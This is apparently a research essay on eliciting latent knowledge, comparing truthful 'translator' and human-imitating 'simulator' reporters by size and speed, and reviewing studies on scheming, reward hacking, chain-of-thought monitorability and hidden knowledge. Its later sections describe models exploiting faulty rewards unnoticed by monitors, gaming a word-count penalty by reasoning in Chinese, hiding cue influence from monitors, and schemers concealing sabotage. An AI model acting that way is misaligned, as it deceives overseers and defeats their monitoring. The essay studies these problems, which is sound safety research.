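However, S is fixed only if the simulator's method of inference is fixed. A reporter that copies the guard's hasty reasoning has a fixed S, but it loses points when someone better informed supplies the labels. The stronger simulator that Christiano and colleagues describe does the best inference it can in the guard's model. It can't do perfect inference, because some problems take exponentially long. For example, an observer as clever as the operator may never decipher a message the operator encrypts. Harder training questions therefore make the best available simulator slower.

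The translator might avoid this work by reading off the results of inference the predictor has already done to forecast the footage, while the simulator starts again from the pictures. A commenter asked why this reuse wouldn't shorten the translator's description as well as its running time. The reply was that it does, but by no more than the length of the description of the person's model, which doesn't grow with the predictor. The saving in time can be as large as all the computation the simulator spends on inference, which rises as computers improve.

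### Three sizes of predictor

Suppose the guard's model has N variables and the predictor's has M. Running either model once takes 1,000 gates per variable. The translator uses 0.1% as many gates as the predictor, so T is M gates. The simulator tests 100 explanations of the footage, each with one run of the guard's model, so S is 100,000N gates.

The table also includes two more elaborate simulators. One runs a model of size 2N, slightly better informed than the guard, 1,000 times. The other is trained on questions so hard that it has to do as much extra work as the predictor did, which adds 1,000M gates. All these rates are invented, and the entries are in multiples of N gates.

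| Predictor's size | Translator | Plain simulator | Simulator with a 2N model | Simulator facing hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2N | 2 | 100,000 | 2.1 million | 102,000 |
| 1,000N | 1,000 | 100,000 | 2.1 million | 1.1 million |
| 10¹²N | 10¹² | 100,000 | 2.1 million | About 10¹⁵ |

The translator is the smallest design with the first two predictors. The plain simulator becomes smaller than the translator once the predictor passes 100,000N, and the simulator with the 2N model does so at 2.1 million N. At 10¹²N the plain simulator uses ten million times fewer gates than the translator. But if the questions grow as fast as the predictor, the translator stays smaller at every size, by a factor of about 1,000 in the last row.

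If translation took ten times as many gates, the crossing points would come at predictors a tenth of the size. There is a crossing point as long as T keeps growing with the predictor and S doesn't.

T doesn't have to grow, though. If the larger predictor covers a thousand more buildings in the same detail, a question about this vault still concerns the same few variables, but the translator has to locate them. The Alignment Research Center's 2022 account of the contest entries gives the example of a predictor that keeps a list of claims in an internal language, where the positions of facts may depend on the order in which the predictor recorded them. A circuit would need gates to search the whole list, so T would grow with the list even if the answer were a single entry. A program with a good index could find the entry in far fewer steps.

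### Keeping the simulator busy

The last column of the table assumes that trainers can find questions that are hard for the simulator and easy for the translator. Encryption shows how narrow the range of such questions can be. Suppose the operator sends an accomplice an encrypted message and later labels questions about what it said. If the key has 20 bits, a simulator can try all the million or so possibilities with little computation. If it has 128 bits, neither the predictor nor the simulator can read the message, so the translator has nothing to translate. With a 40-bit key, there are about a trillion possibilities. A predictor large enough to try them all might decode the message, and the simulator would have to repeat the search. For a predictor a thousand times larger, the keys would have to be about ten bits longer.

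Decoding the message must also help the predictor forecast footage, since that is its only purpose. The simulator has access to the footage too, so if the accomplice holds the decoded message up to the camera, the simulator can read it there. A useful question would be about a message that affects the footage without appearing in it, such as a list of ten orders, only one of which the accomplice carries out on camera.

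Christiano and colleagues weren't sure that a simulator would have to solve any such problem to match all the training labels, or that the translator would get more questions right. Trainers would also have to rule out other ways of speeding up the simulator that save more time than translation does. Even so, they thought this counterexample left much more hope than their earlier ones, and they couldn't rule out that a clever set of questions would give the translator a lasting advantage.

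Trainers could also enlarge the model that the simulator has to run by having AI assistants teach the labellers new science, which increases N. On the table's figures, the plain simulator stays larger than the translator as long as the labellers' model has more than one hundred-thousandth as many variables as the predictor. For a predictor of 10¹² variables, the threshold is ten million.

People's understanding may not keep up as models grow. Christiano and colleagues compare training a future version of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with training a system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Training the explainer could well take much more computation. If gradient descent (the repeated small adjustments that train a network) generally learns more efficiently than people do, developers on a fixed budget will end up with a predictor that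 their labellers understand less and less.

A commenter noted that assistants should lengthen the simulator's description as well as its running time. One of the report's authors agreed, but expected the effect on running time to matter more. There may be a fixed limit on how complex an account of the world people can reach through science, however much help they have. The assistants would probably share parameters with the predictor, so they would add little that it didn't already contain. Computation is easier to add without limit, because a reporter needs relatively few high-quality labels, and trainers can spend far more computation on each label than the predictor spends on an episode.

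This could be useful even if the translator isn't the fastest reporter. Christiano and colleagues would settle for training that forces the fastest reporter to contain a translator, even if it also uses misleading shortcuts. People could then try to learn the shortcuts and the translator separately and keep only the translator. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough to produce such reporters.

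### A model only twice the size of the guard's

Checks that compare many answers could also raise S. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a thief will take the diamond unless the vault system stops him. The system stops him in 1% of episodes, and in another 1% it tampers with the camera to hide the theft. The footage therefore looks normal in about 2% of episodes.

Some of the system's plans repeatedly read one location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt adjacent memory and help disable the camera. The predictor has learned that tampering occurs in 49% of the episodes with such plans. The guard can see that the plan does this but doesn't know that it matters, so she still expects tampering in 1% of them. Yet the footage looks normal in about half of these episodes.

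For these plans, the translator reports tampering in 49% of episodes and a safe diamond in 1%, and the two reports are statistically independent. The simulator attributes each normal-looking film to either tampering or a successful defence, which the guard considers equally likely. It therefore reports each in about 25% of episodes but almost never reports both together, whereas two independent events of that frequency would coincide in about 6% of episodes. A penalty on such correlations would favour the translator.

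A dishonest reporter can avoid the penalty by adjusting its answers until the pattern disappears. It first has to find out whether the guard expects too much or too little normal footage for this kind of plan. It could get this from the model of size 2N in the table, without running the full predictor.

A commenter doubted that a model of size 2N could catch most of the errors that a model of size 10¹²N would. Suppose some plans use a trick that the smaller model understands, and others use a trick that only the predictor understands. The dishonest reporter would pass the check on the first kind of plan but fail on the second, where the translator would pass. Trainers could then make the penalty strong enough for training to favor the translator.

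A defender of the counterexample replied that the larger model isn't much better at prediction. The most suspicious patterns should come from the guard's biggest errors, which a slightly better model would also detect, and a rough estimate of an error's size is enough to hide most of the pattern. A reporter that does slightly worse on the check can still win because it is faster or simpler.

This answer is fairly convincing for errors that appear often in training. It is weaker for the thefts that matter most, because a much larger model should predict better when nobody understands the trick. The number of such tricks that the trainers manage to include in the checks may matter more than the sizes of the models. The defender also said that if somebody designed a check on which the translator always did best, it wouldn't be clear how to extend the counterexample, though he suspected someone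 could.

The commenter also raised the possibility of a reporter that uses the small model when that model captures everything relevant, and translates otherwise. The reporter would need a way to recognise, with little computation, when the small model is sufficient. If it had one, it might as well report what is true according to the small model, which would make it reasonably honest.

### The predictor's state as a random seed

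In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Many proposals looked for a feature other than size or speed that distinguishes the two reporters.

One group rewarded reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state, because a simulator gives the same answers whenever the footage is the same. The Center's counterexample is a simulator that uses the predictor's state as a random seed. Suppose the footage would leave the guard 75% sure that the diamond is there. The simulator picks two bits of the state that look random and answers "no" if both are 1 and "yes" otherwise, which takes one extra AND gate. Its answers now vary between worlds as often as the guard's uncertainty allows, but the variation has nothing to do with whether the diamond is there.

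The trick shows that if S is already well below T, rewarding varied answers won't raise it above T, because the simulator can add the variation with almost no extra computation, but the trick doesn't make a slow simulator fast.

A stronger proposal rewards answers that help a second AI system, for instance by helping it guess the predictor's activations. If that system has limited computing power, it may be unable to use answers based on a random seed. The reporter could instead hide information in its choice of words, or in answers to questions that the footage leaves open. Thirty arbitrary yes-or-no answers can carry 30 bits, while thirty honest answers that are each 99% predictable carry only about 2.4 bits in total. Developers could restrict the wording and check the answers against one another, which might make hiding information much harder. The Center replied that some facts, such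 as what is happening on the far side of the moon, are nearly independent of everything else. It gave prizes to proposals in this group because breaking them took an additional pessimistic assumption.

Another group of entries relied on training a model to compress the predictor's state, keeping only what a reporter needs for a set of questions. The best compressor might work out what the guard would believe and store only that, which would let it discard everything she doesn't understand. But the simplest way to work out her beliefs is to list every world she considers possible, and 40 independent yes-or-no facts give about a trillion worlds. The Center wasn't sure that any reporter could work out her beliefs in a feasible time, and expected that in practice the best compressor would translate in some places and imitate people in others.

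Sam Marks proposed penalising reporters that change their answers abruptly. Suppose a thief raises a false screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until the movement fits between two frames. The simulator reports a theft every time until then, when it suddenly reports that the diamond is safe. The translator's answers hardly change. But the penalty depends on how much the world has changed, which is difficult to measure. If the predictor stores sentences, adding the word "not" changes its state only slightly but represents a large change in the world, so the translator's answers may change more abruptly than the simulator's.

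### Can translation outgrow the predictor?

If T stays below S, a preference for small or fast reporters is enough to select the translator. If T passes S but remains a small fraction of the predictor's computation, a translator is still practical to use, but developers need some other way to select it. If T can grow without limit relative to the predictor, no training method that uses a reasonable amount of compute will find the translator.

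Christiano rejects the last case. He accepts that the translator can grow without limit, but only as the predictor grows, and mentions 0.1% of the predictor's complexity as a possible figure. The table also uses this figure. He would say that the predictor knows a fact only if it uses that fact to act differently and so forecast better. On this definition, the translator should be no more complex than the part of the predictor that uses facts in this way, plus an amount that depends only on the person's model.

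Critics replied that this definition leaves out some of what people want to ask. Suppose the predictor expects a screen to cover the camera. Events behind the screen may not affect the footage, so by this definition the predictor doesn't know about them, even if its state represents them. The objection is strongest when the predictor tracks hidden events anyway. If it has no reason to track them, there would be nothing for a translator of any size to report. If the screen later rips, the events behind it do affect the forecast, and the definition covers them.

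Friedl et al. (2026) state the problem formally using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how variables, an agent's decisions and its goals affect one another. They define an honest system as one that accurately reports its beliefs, including beliefs about variables the person can't see. Any bound on T depends on a definition of this kind, because the definition determines which of the predictor's internal quantities the reporter has to translate.

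A bound also depends on how much computation an answer can take and still count as known. People can recall the capital of Canada at once, need a moment to work out that 26 × 37 is 962, and may know how to factorise a number of several hundred digits but be unable to finish in a lifetime. One proposal puts all three on a single scale by scoring the best program for each question on its length and running time, as Levin's measure does. An answerer then knows whatever it can work out within a chosen score, and the limit can be higher for a more powerful answerer.

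This lets us bound T for a particular question. To find out whether the diamond is inside the vault, a reporter can look up the diamond's position and the vault's boundaries, if the predictor stores both, and make six comparisons, two for each dimension. If the predictor doesn't store the boundaries, the reporter needs another program to derive them from what it does store, and so on. Adding up the programs gives an upper limit on T, usually a loose one.

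No such limit covers every question a person might ask, since there is always a more complicated one. But a guard needs answers to only a limited number of questions, and developers could list them in advance and train a reporter for those alone. The limit on T would then be finite but could still be far above S.

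## Do trained networks behave like minimal circuits?

A preference for small or fast reporters matters only if something applies it, and ordinary training doesn't. Developers fix a network's size before training starts. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. A standard network does the same arithmetic on every question, whether or not the results affect the answer. Training therefore gives a translator that needs a million gates no advantage over a simulator that needs a billion, if both fit in the network.

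### What gradient descent prefers

Gradient descent favours some networks over others that fit the labels equally well, but not by counting gates. Weight decay, for instance, favours a small sum of squared weights. If a unit receives the same signal along two wires, weights of 1 and 0 give the same result as weights of ½ and ½. The sum of squares is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second, so weight decay spreads the weight over both wires, whereas a preference for small circuits would remove one.

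Developers usually make a question answerer by fine-tuning a network that already predicts text, and fine-tuning makes small changes to its weights more easily than large ones. If the network already computes what a person would say, connecting that result to the output is probably a smaller change than building a translator. R, the number of gates needed to copy an answer, would then matter more than T or S.

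In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger discussed evidence that training favours simple functions. Mingard and colleagues had found that gradient descent and random draws of the weights have similar probabilities of producing a given function, counting only draws that fit the training data. Random draws favour functions that leave many weights free. If each weight has 16 possible values, a function that fixes 100 weights turns up about a trillion times as often as one that fixes 110. This resembles a simplicity prior, since it doesn't depend on running time.

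Hubinger also cited evidence against this picture. Copies of the language model BERT, all fine-tuned in the same way, sometimes behaved very differently on new tasks. He leaned slightly towards the first picture but considered both plausible. To the extent that the second is right, one training run could produce a translator and another a simulator from the same labels, and comparing the sizes of the two would not predict which one a given run produces.

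### Does training produce inner searches?

Some of the simulators compared so far work by search, testing many explanations of the footage in the guard's model. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, a post from 2022, argues that training is much less likely to produce such designs than people had assumed. People usually expect them because a search with a simple objective is a short program, but this reason is decisive only if description length is limited and computation is unlimited. Human programmers roughly meet these conditions, because their time is worth more than the computer's.

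Gradient descent trains a network with a fixed amount of computation. The post's example is 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-adds per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. If judging one candidate took five steps of a million operations each, the network could judge at most 1,000 candidates, and doing so would take computation away from a better rule of thumb.

The post allows for exceptions. Some tasks, such as solving randomly generated mazes, have few regularities for a rule of thumb to exploit. Future training methods might also restrict description length, as the limited size of the genome does in evolution. The argument also covers only search, so a network could still pursue a goal the way a thermostat does, by comparing the current state with the desired one.

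John Wentworth replied that some rules of thumb are useful for almost any problem, and that search has a recursive structure. Both would make a general search more efficient than the post assumed. Part of the dispute was over what counts as search. The post treated a process as more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. By that standard, AlphaZero is a clear case because it considers tens of thousands of game positions before a move, while a person who weighs a few dozen options is not. A defender of inner search replied that any general method of solving problems counts, including working through subproblems and analogies.

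If the post is right, it undermines a premise of Hubinger's 2019 reduction for the networks people actually train. It is less reassuring about question answering, because a network can reproduce the guard's mistakes without any search, using a rule such as "yes whenever the picture shows a diamond". The argument makes elaborate simulators less likely, but not simple rules that make the same mistakes.

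### Is a preference for speed affordable?

Developers could add the missing preference for speed. In his 2022 talk, Hubinger granted that deceptive models do worse on speed, but he called a bias towards speed "extremely uncompetitive". Developers build larger models because extra computation lets training find simpler algorithms that do better.

His main evidence was machine translation experiments in which researchers varied the size of the model's internal representation. Test error was highest at about the smallest size that fitted the training data almost perfectly, and larger models did better. He concluded that real-world data follow a simplicity prior, so forcing models to use less computation makes them generalise badly.

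This evidence against minimal circuits is weaker than it looks. The experiments found the smallest network that gradient descent could fit to the data, which may be far larger than the smallest network that fits it. If networks of that size did worst, smaller networks that fitted the data imperfectly also did better, so the result doesn't count against choosing a small network with an accuracy threshold below 100%. The result also concerns the size of whole models, whereas Christiano's proposal penalises only the reporter.

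In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith tries to estimate how much computation deception takes. A schemer is a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later. It has to work out that performing well serves its aim and keep checking whether it is time to act. If it sabotages its work in the meantime, it also has to hide the sabotage. Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence. If the initial decision takes ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the computation. Scheming lets the model have a simpler goal, but this might reduce the parameters needed only slightly, because pointing to a concept such as honesty might take only a million of a trillion parameters, or 0.0001%.

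Carlsmith therefore guessed that the extra reasoning matters more than the simpler goal. He also thought that other factors could outweigh both, such as how much room a model has for its reasoning and when developers stop training. A model with memory might need to make the decision only once.

The same calculation applies to the two reporters. If a network performs a trillion operations per question, and each counts as a gate, the difference between the billion-gate simulator and the million-gate translator is about 0.1% of the network's computation. That is a far larger share than Christiano's 9,000 bits are of a trillion-bit model, but ordinary training may be too imprecise to respond to either difference.

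A mild preference for speed has since become common in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Hubinger noted in 2022 that a chain of thought could provide such a preference, because a model can write less on easy questions. Developers now often reward models for short reasoning as well as correct answers, and how much accuracy this loses depends on the method.

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tested a model with about a billion parameters that earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 0.005 points per token (a word or piece of a word). On school-level mathematics problems, training shortened its average response from 78.4 tokens to 29.4 and lowered its accuracy from 53.9% to 35.6%. Its average score still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, much as a circuit can save gates by getting the hard questions wrong.

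*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) reports that length penalties inevitably reduce performance, and that stronger ones reduce it faster. But the method in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) matched the accuracy of a penalty spread evenly over all steps while using an average of 3,486 tokens instead of 4,676. A moderate preference for speed seems compatible with good performance if the penalty falls on the right steps, but none of these results shows the same for a preference strong enough to rule out a simulator.

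### Shorter reasoning and hidden reasoning

Penalising length might remove a model's reasoning about what somebody wants to hear, or only the written record of it. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, came close to testing this. They trained three reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, using three kinds of length pressure. One cut off any response at a fixed length, one stated a target length in the prompt, and one rewarded correct responses for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem. They tested the models trained on stated targets at three lengths, giving 15 cases to compare with the original models.

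They then added a cue to new questions and asked a second model, which saw only the written reasoning, whether the cue had influenced the answer. Some cues revealed the user's opinions, for instance through emails or browsing history. Others named a wrong answer to a medical question and claimed that most colleagues believed it. The score combines how often the second model detects a real influence with how often it avoids false alarms. A perfect score is 1.

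For users' opinions, no score fell by more than 0.08, although some models wrote up to 70% less. Even the shortest reasoning usually opened with a summary of the user's views. The medical cues were harder to detect under the tightest length target, where one model's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. For another model, the monitor classified the reasoning as ignoring the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the cued answer, up from 6% before training. In other cases, the reasoning still mentioned the colleagues but presented their view as confirming a clinical argument.

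So heavy compression hid the influence of the medical cues without removing it. The trained models were no more sycophantic than the originals, which is mildly reassuring because copying a suggested answer takes much less writing than working out a diagnosis. But the training rewarded only correct mathematics, so it never rewarded agreeing with a mistaken person. Lewis-Lim et al. also tested only cues about users and colleagues, not reasoning about the process that assigns the score.

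They found a different side effect when they asked other models to predict a trained model's answers to related questions. In 11 of 15 cases, the trained model's written reasoning helped with these predictions significantly less than before training, mostly because the trained models had become less consistent. Before training, one model said "yes" to diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and "no" for 99% of the rest. After training, it said "yes" in 91% of samples for the first group, about half for patients with borderline levels and a quarter for those with normal levels. Its reasoning still treated glucose as the main factor. A network under pressure to be brief can therefore become less accurate in a way that doesn't match any person's beliefs.

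Lewis-Lim and colleagues also summarise two earlier experiments on length penalties. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that penalising word count had no consistent effect on how much a monitor could learn from the reasoning, though models learned to exploit the reward by reasoning in Chinese. Chinese text has few spaces, so a word counter may find very few words in it. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found that length penalties made reasoning harder to monitor in toy tasks.

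Reasoning about the grader can be absent even without a length penalty. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained pairs of models on the same prompts, one with a correct reward and one with a faulty reward. In one task, a model divided a preference score between two responses that people had rated equally good, one from Google's Gemini and one from Anthropic's Claude. The correct reward gave 1 point for an even split. The faulty reward gave 1 point for assigning 0.9 to Gemini and 0.1 to Claude, and 0.6 points for an even split.

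Averaged over three tasks, the models trained with the faulty reward exploited it in 87% of their outputs, while those trained with the correct reward produced such outputs 5% of the time. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the exploits, because the reasoning mostly discussed the task as the prompt stated it. The models may have thought about the grader without writing it down, or they may not have needed to think about it, since "prefer Gemini" is a simple habit that training can build directly. In the second case, they would be like the translator with a hard-coded rule for sunlight.

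When Yan and Hewitt trained the models with a description of the reward in the prompt, the monitor's score rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, and the models wrote openly about the faulty reward in their reasoning. Yan and Hewitt used a language model to infer the description from outputs with different rewards, so they didn't need to know the flaw in advance.

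### When does reasoning about the grader pay?

A model trained on one task can learn a habit that suits that task's grader. With thousands of tasks, it could learn thousands of habits, or it could learn to work out each time what the grader rewards. Reinforcement learning (RL) makes behaviour more frequent when it earns a high score. *Physics of RL* explores the choice between habits and reasoning with a mathematical model in which each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about the reward or doesn't. Each approach has its own success rate, which improves with use, and progress on one task partly carries over to similar tasks.

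A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the variety of tasks matters. Suppose the model reasons about the grader in one attempt in 1,000, and those attempts succeed 90% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. In the simplest equations, the logarithm of the odds that the model reasons about the grader grows at a rate equal to the gap in success, here 0.4. Reaching even odds takes ln(999) / 0.4, or about 17 units of training time. If the other attempts come to succeed as often before then, the gap closes and reasoning about the grader stays rare. With ten tasks, each passing on half of its effect to the other nine, the logarithm of the odds grows 5.5 times as fast, and the model reaches even odds after about 3 units.

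Habits can also carry over between tasks, so the outcome depends on which approach carries over better. *Physics of RL* assumes that reasoning about the reward gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as direct skill. In its simulations under those assumptions, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and enough variety can make up for its very low starting frequency.

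Separate habits correspond to the translator's growing list of exceptions, and reasoning about the grader corresponds to a general model of the person. But the post leaves out speed penalties, such as length penalties, and a commenter asked for a version that includes the resources each approach uses. The post's model is also a set of equations, not based on a trained language model. The post proposes testing it by giving small language models known differences in skill and measuring whether training follows the predicted curves.

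The starting point of training on scores could also keep a network from becoming a minimal circuit. In another toy model, from Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, the strategies a model already uses improve with practice, so its final strategy can depend on which ones it tried first. A network that starts out predicting people might keep doing so even if a smaller truthful design exists.

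### Networks pruned to small circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI have come closest to finding minimal circuits inside language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small models on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task they searched for the smallest part of the network that still performed well enough. They removed units by freezing them at their average activation, and used a training procedure to balance the number of units kept against errors on the task. This matches the definition of a minimal circuit with an accuracy threshold, except that the search covers only the parts of one trained network. Even there the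 search is imperfect, and the researchers removed some useless units by hand.

At any given level of error, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit that determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark has only 12 units and 9 connections. Freezing only the few units in a circuit ruined performance on its task.

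These counts include each connection once, but the network applies the same connections at every position in the text, so nine connections may do hundreds of multiplications. The counts are therefore closer to description length than to circuit size, which is the number of gates, so a preference for sparse weights wouldn't penalise a reporter that repeats the same inference many times.

One of the small circuits decides whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two, but it can fail when the list is long. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the text so far, and calls for two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, but two in 100 tokens give only 0.02, so the circuit can misclassify a long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed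 it in the full sparse model. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability, so the shortcut was not a by-product of sparsity.

The bracket circuit matches the labels and has no model of any person, but it gives false answers on unfamiliar inputs. In this way it is like the rule "yes whenever the footage shows a diamond". The experiment doesn't test which design prevails when the labels are mistaken, because each of the 20 tasks has an unambiguous correct answer.

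Sparse models could still help with a problem ARC raised, which is that people may be unable to recognise a simulated person in a tangled network. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models. But sparsity makes models less capable, and Gao and colleagues describe theirs as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

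### Networks that hold both answers

A trained network can compute both the correct answer and a mistaken person's answer. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, built 12 datasets and fine-tuned models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The resulting network has to contain both the correct method and Bob's method, and the name determines which one produces the output. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the network's activations, could recover the correct answer even when the output was Bob's. A truthful reporter for such a network can therefore be very small. But the experimenters had trained the network to answer correctly whenever Bob's name was absent, which favored keeping the truth in an easily readable form. A predictor that represents a theft only as a pattern of particles has had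 no such training.

Later experiments have mostly studied models that withhold something they know. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it, then recovered the word both by questioning the model and by analysing its activations. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), they trained models to act on a fact, such as that the user is female, while denying that they knew it. They recovered the fact most effectively by writing the beginning of a reply and letting the model continue. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the first leaves out. These studies show that networks often hold information they do not output, but none examines which answer a smaller or faster reporter would learn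 to give.

### An experiment on truth, labellers and size

None of the experiments above trains question answerers under a penalty on size or time and then tests whether they give the true answer or the labeller's answer. Such a test looks feasible with existing methods.

Experimenters could start with a frozen language model that can add, and a labeller who adds column by column but never carries. She gets 21 + 35 right because it needs no carrying, but she says that 27 + 35 is 52. If the training questions include only sums without carrying, all of her labels are true, and a translator and a simulator score equally well. The two differ on sums that require carrying. For 27 + 35, a reporter might answer 62 like a translator, 52 like a simulator, or something else, as the bracket circuit might.

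Researchers could estimate T and S beforehand by training reporters of increasing size on both kinds of sum. The smallest reporter to reach, say, 95% accuracy on the true answers would give an estimate of T, and the smallest to do so on the labeller's answers would give an estimate of S. Both estimates would be upper limits, because gradient descent may miss smaller reporters. The main experiment would then train reporters only on the ambiguous sums, with no penalty, with a penalty on the number of connections, and with a penalty on the number of steps.

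If the theory of minimal reporters is a good guide to training, penalised reporters should follow the truth when T is well below S and the labeller when T is well above S. To test R, the experimenters could repeat the experiment with a predictor that has also learned to forecast this labeller's answers, so that a reporter could copy them. They could then replace 1% of the training questions with ones the labeller gets wrong, to see how few predictable errors are enough to change the result. Each version would need several runs, since the same training sometimes produces different behaviour, and enough questions that memorising them takes more connections than using either method.

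Never carrying is a far simpler mistake than a guard misreading camera footage, so this first version would make simulation unrealistically easy. The experimenters could give the labeller more systematic errors, or replace her with a language model that has restricted information, and find out how complicated the labeller has to be before a size penalty favours truthful answers.
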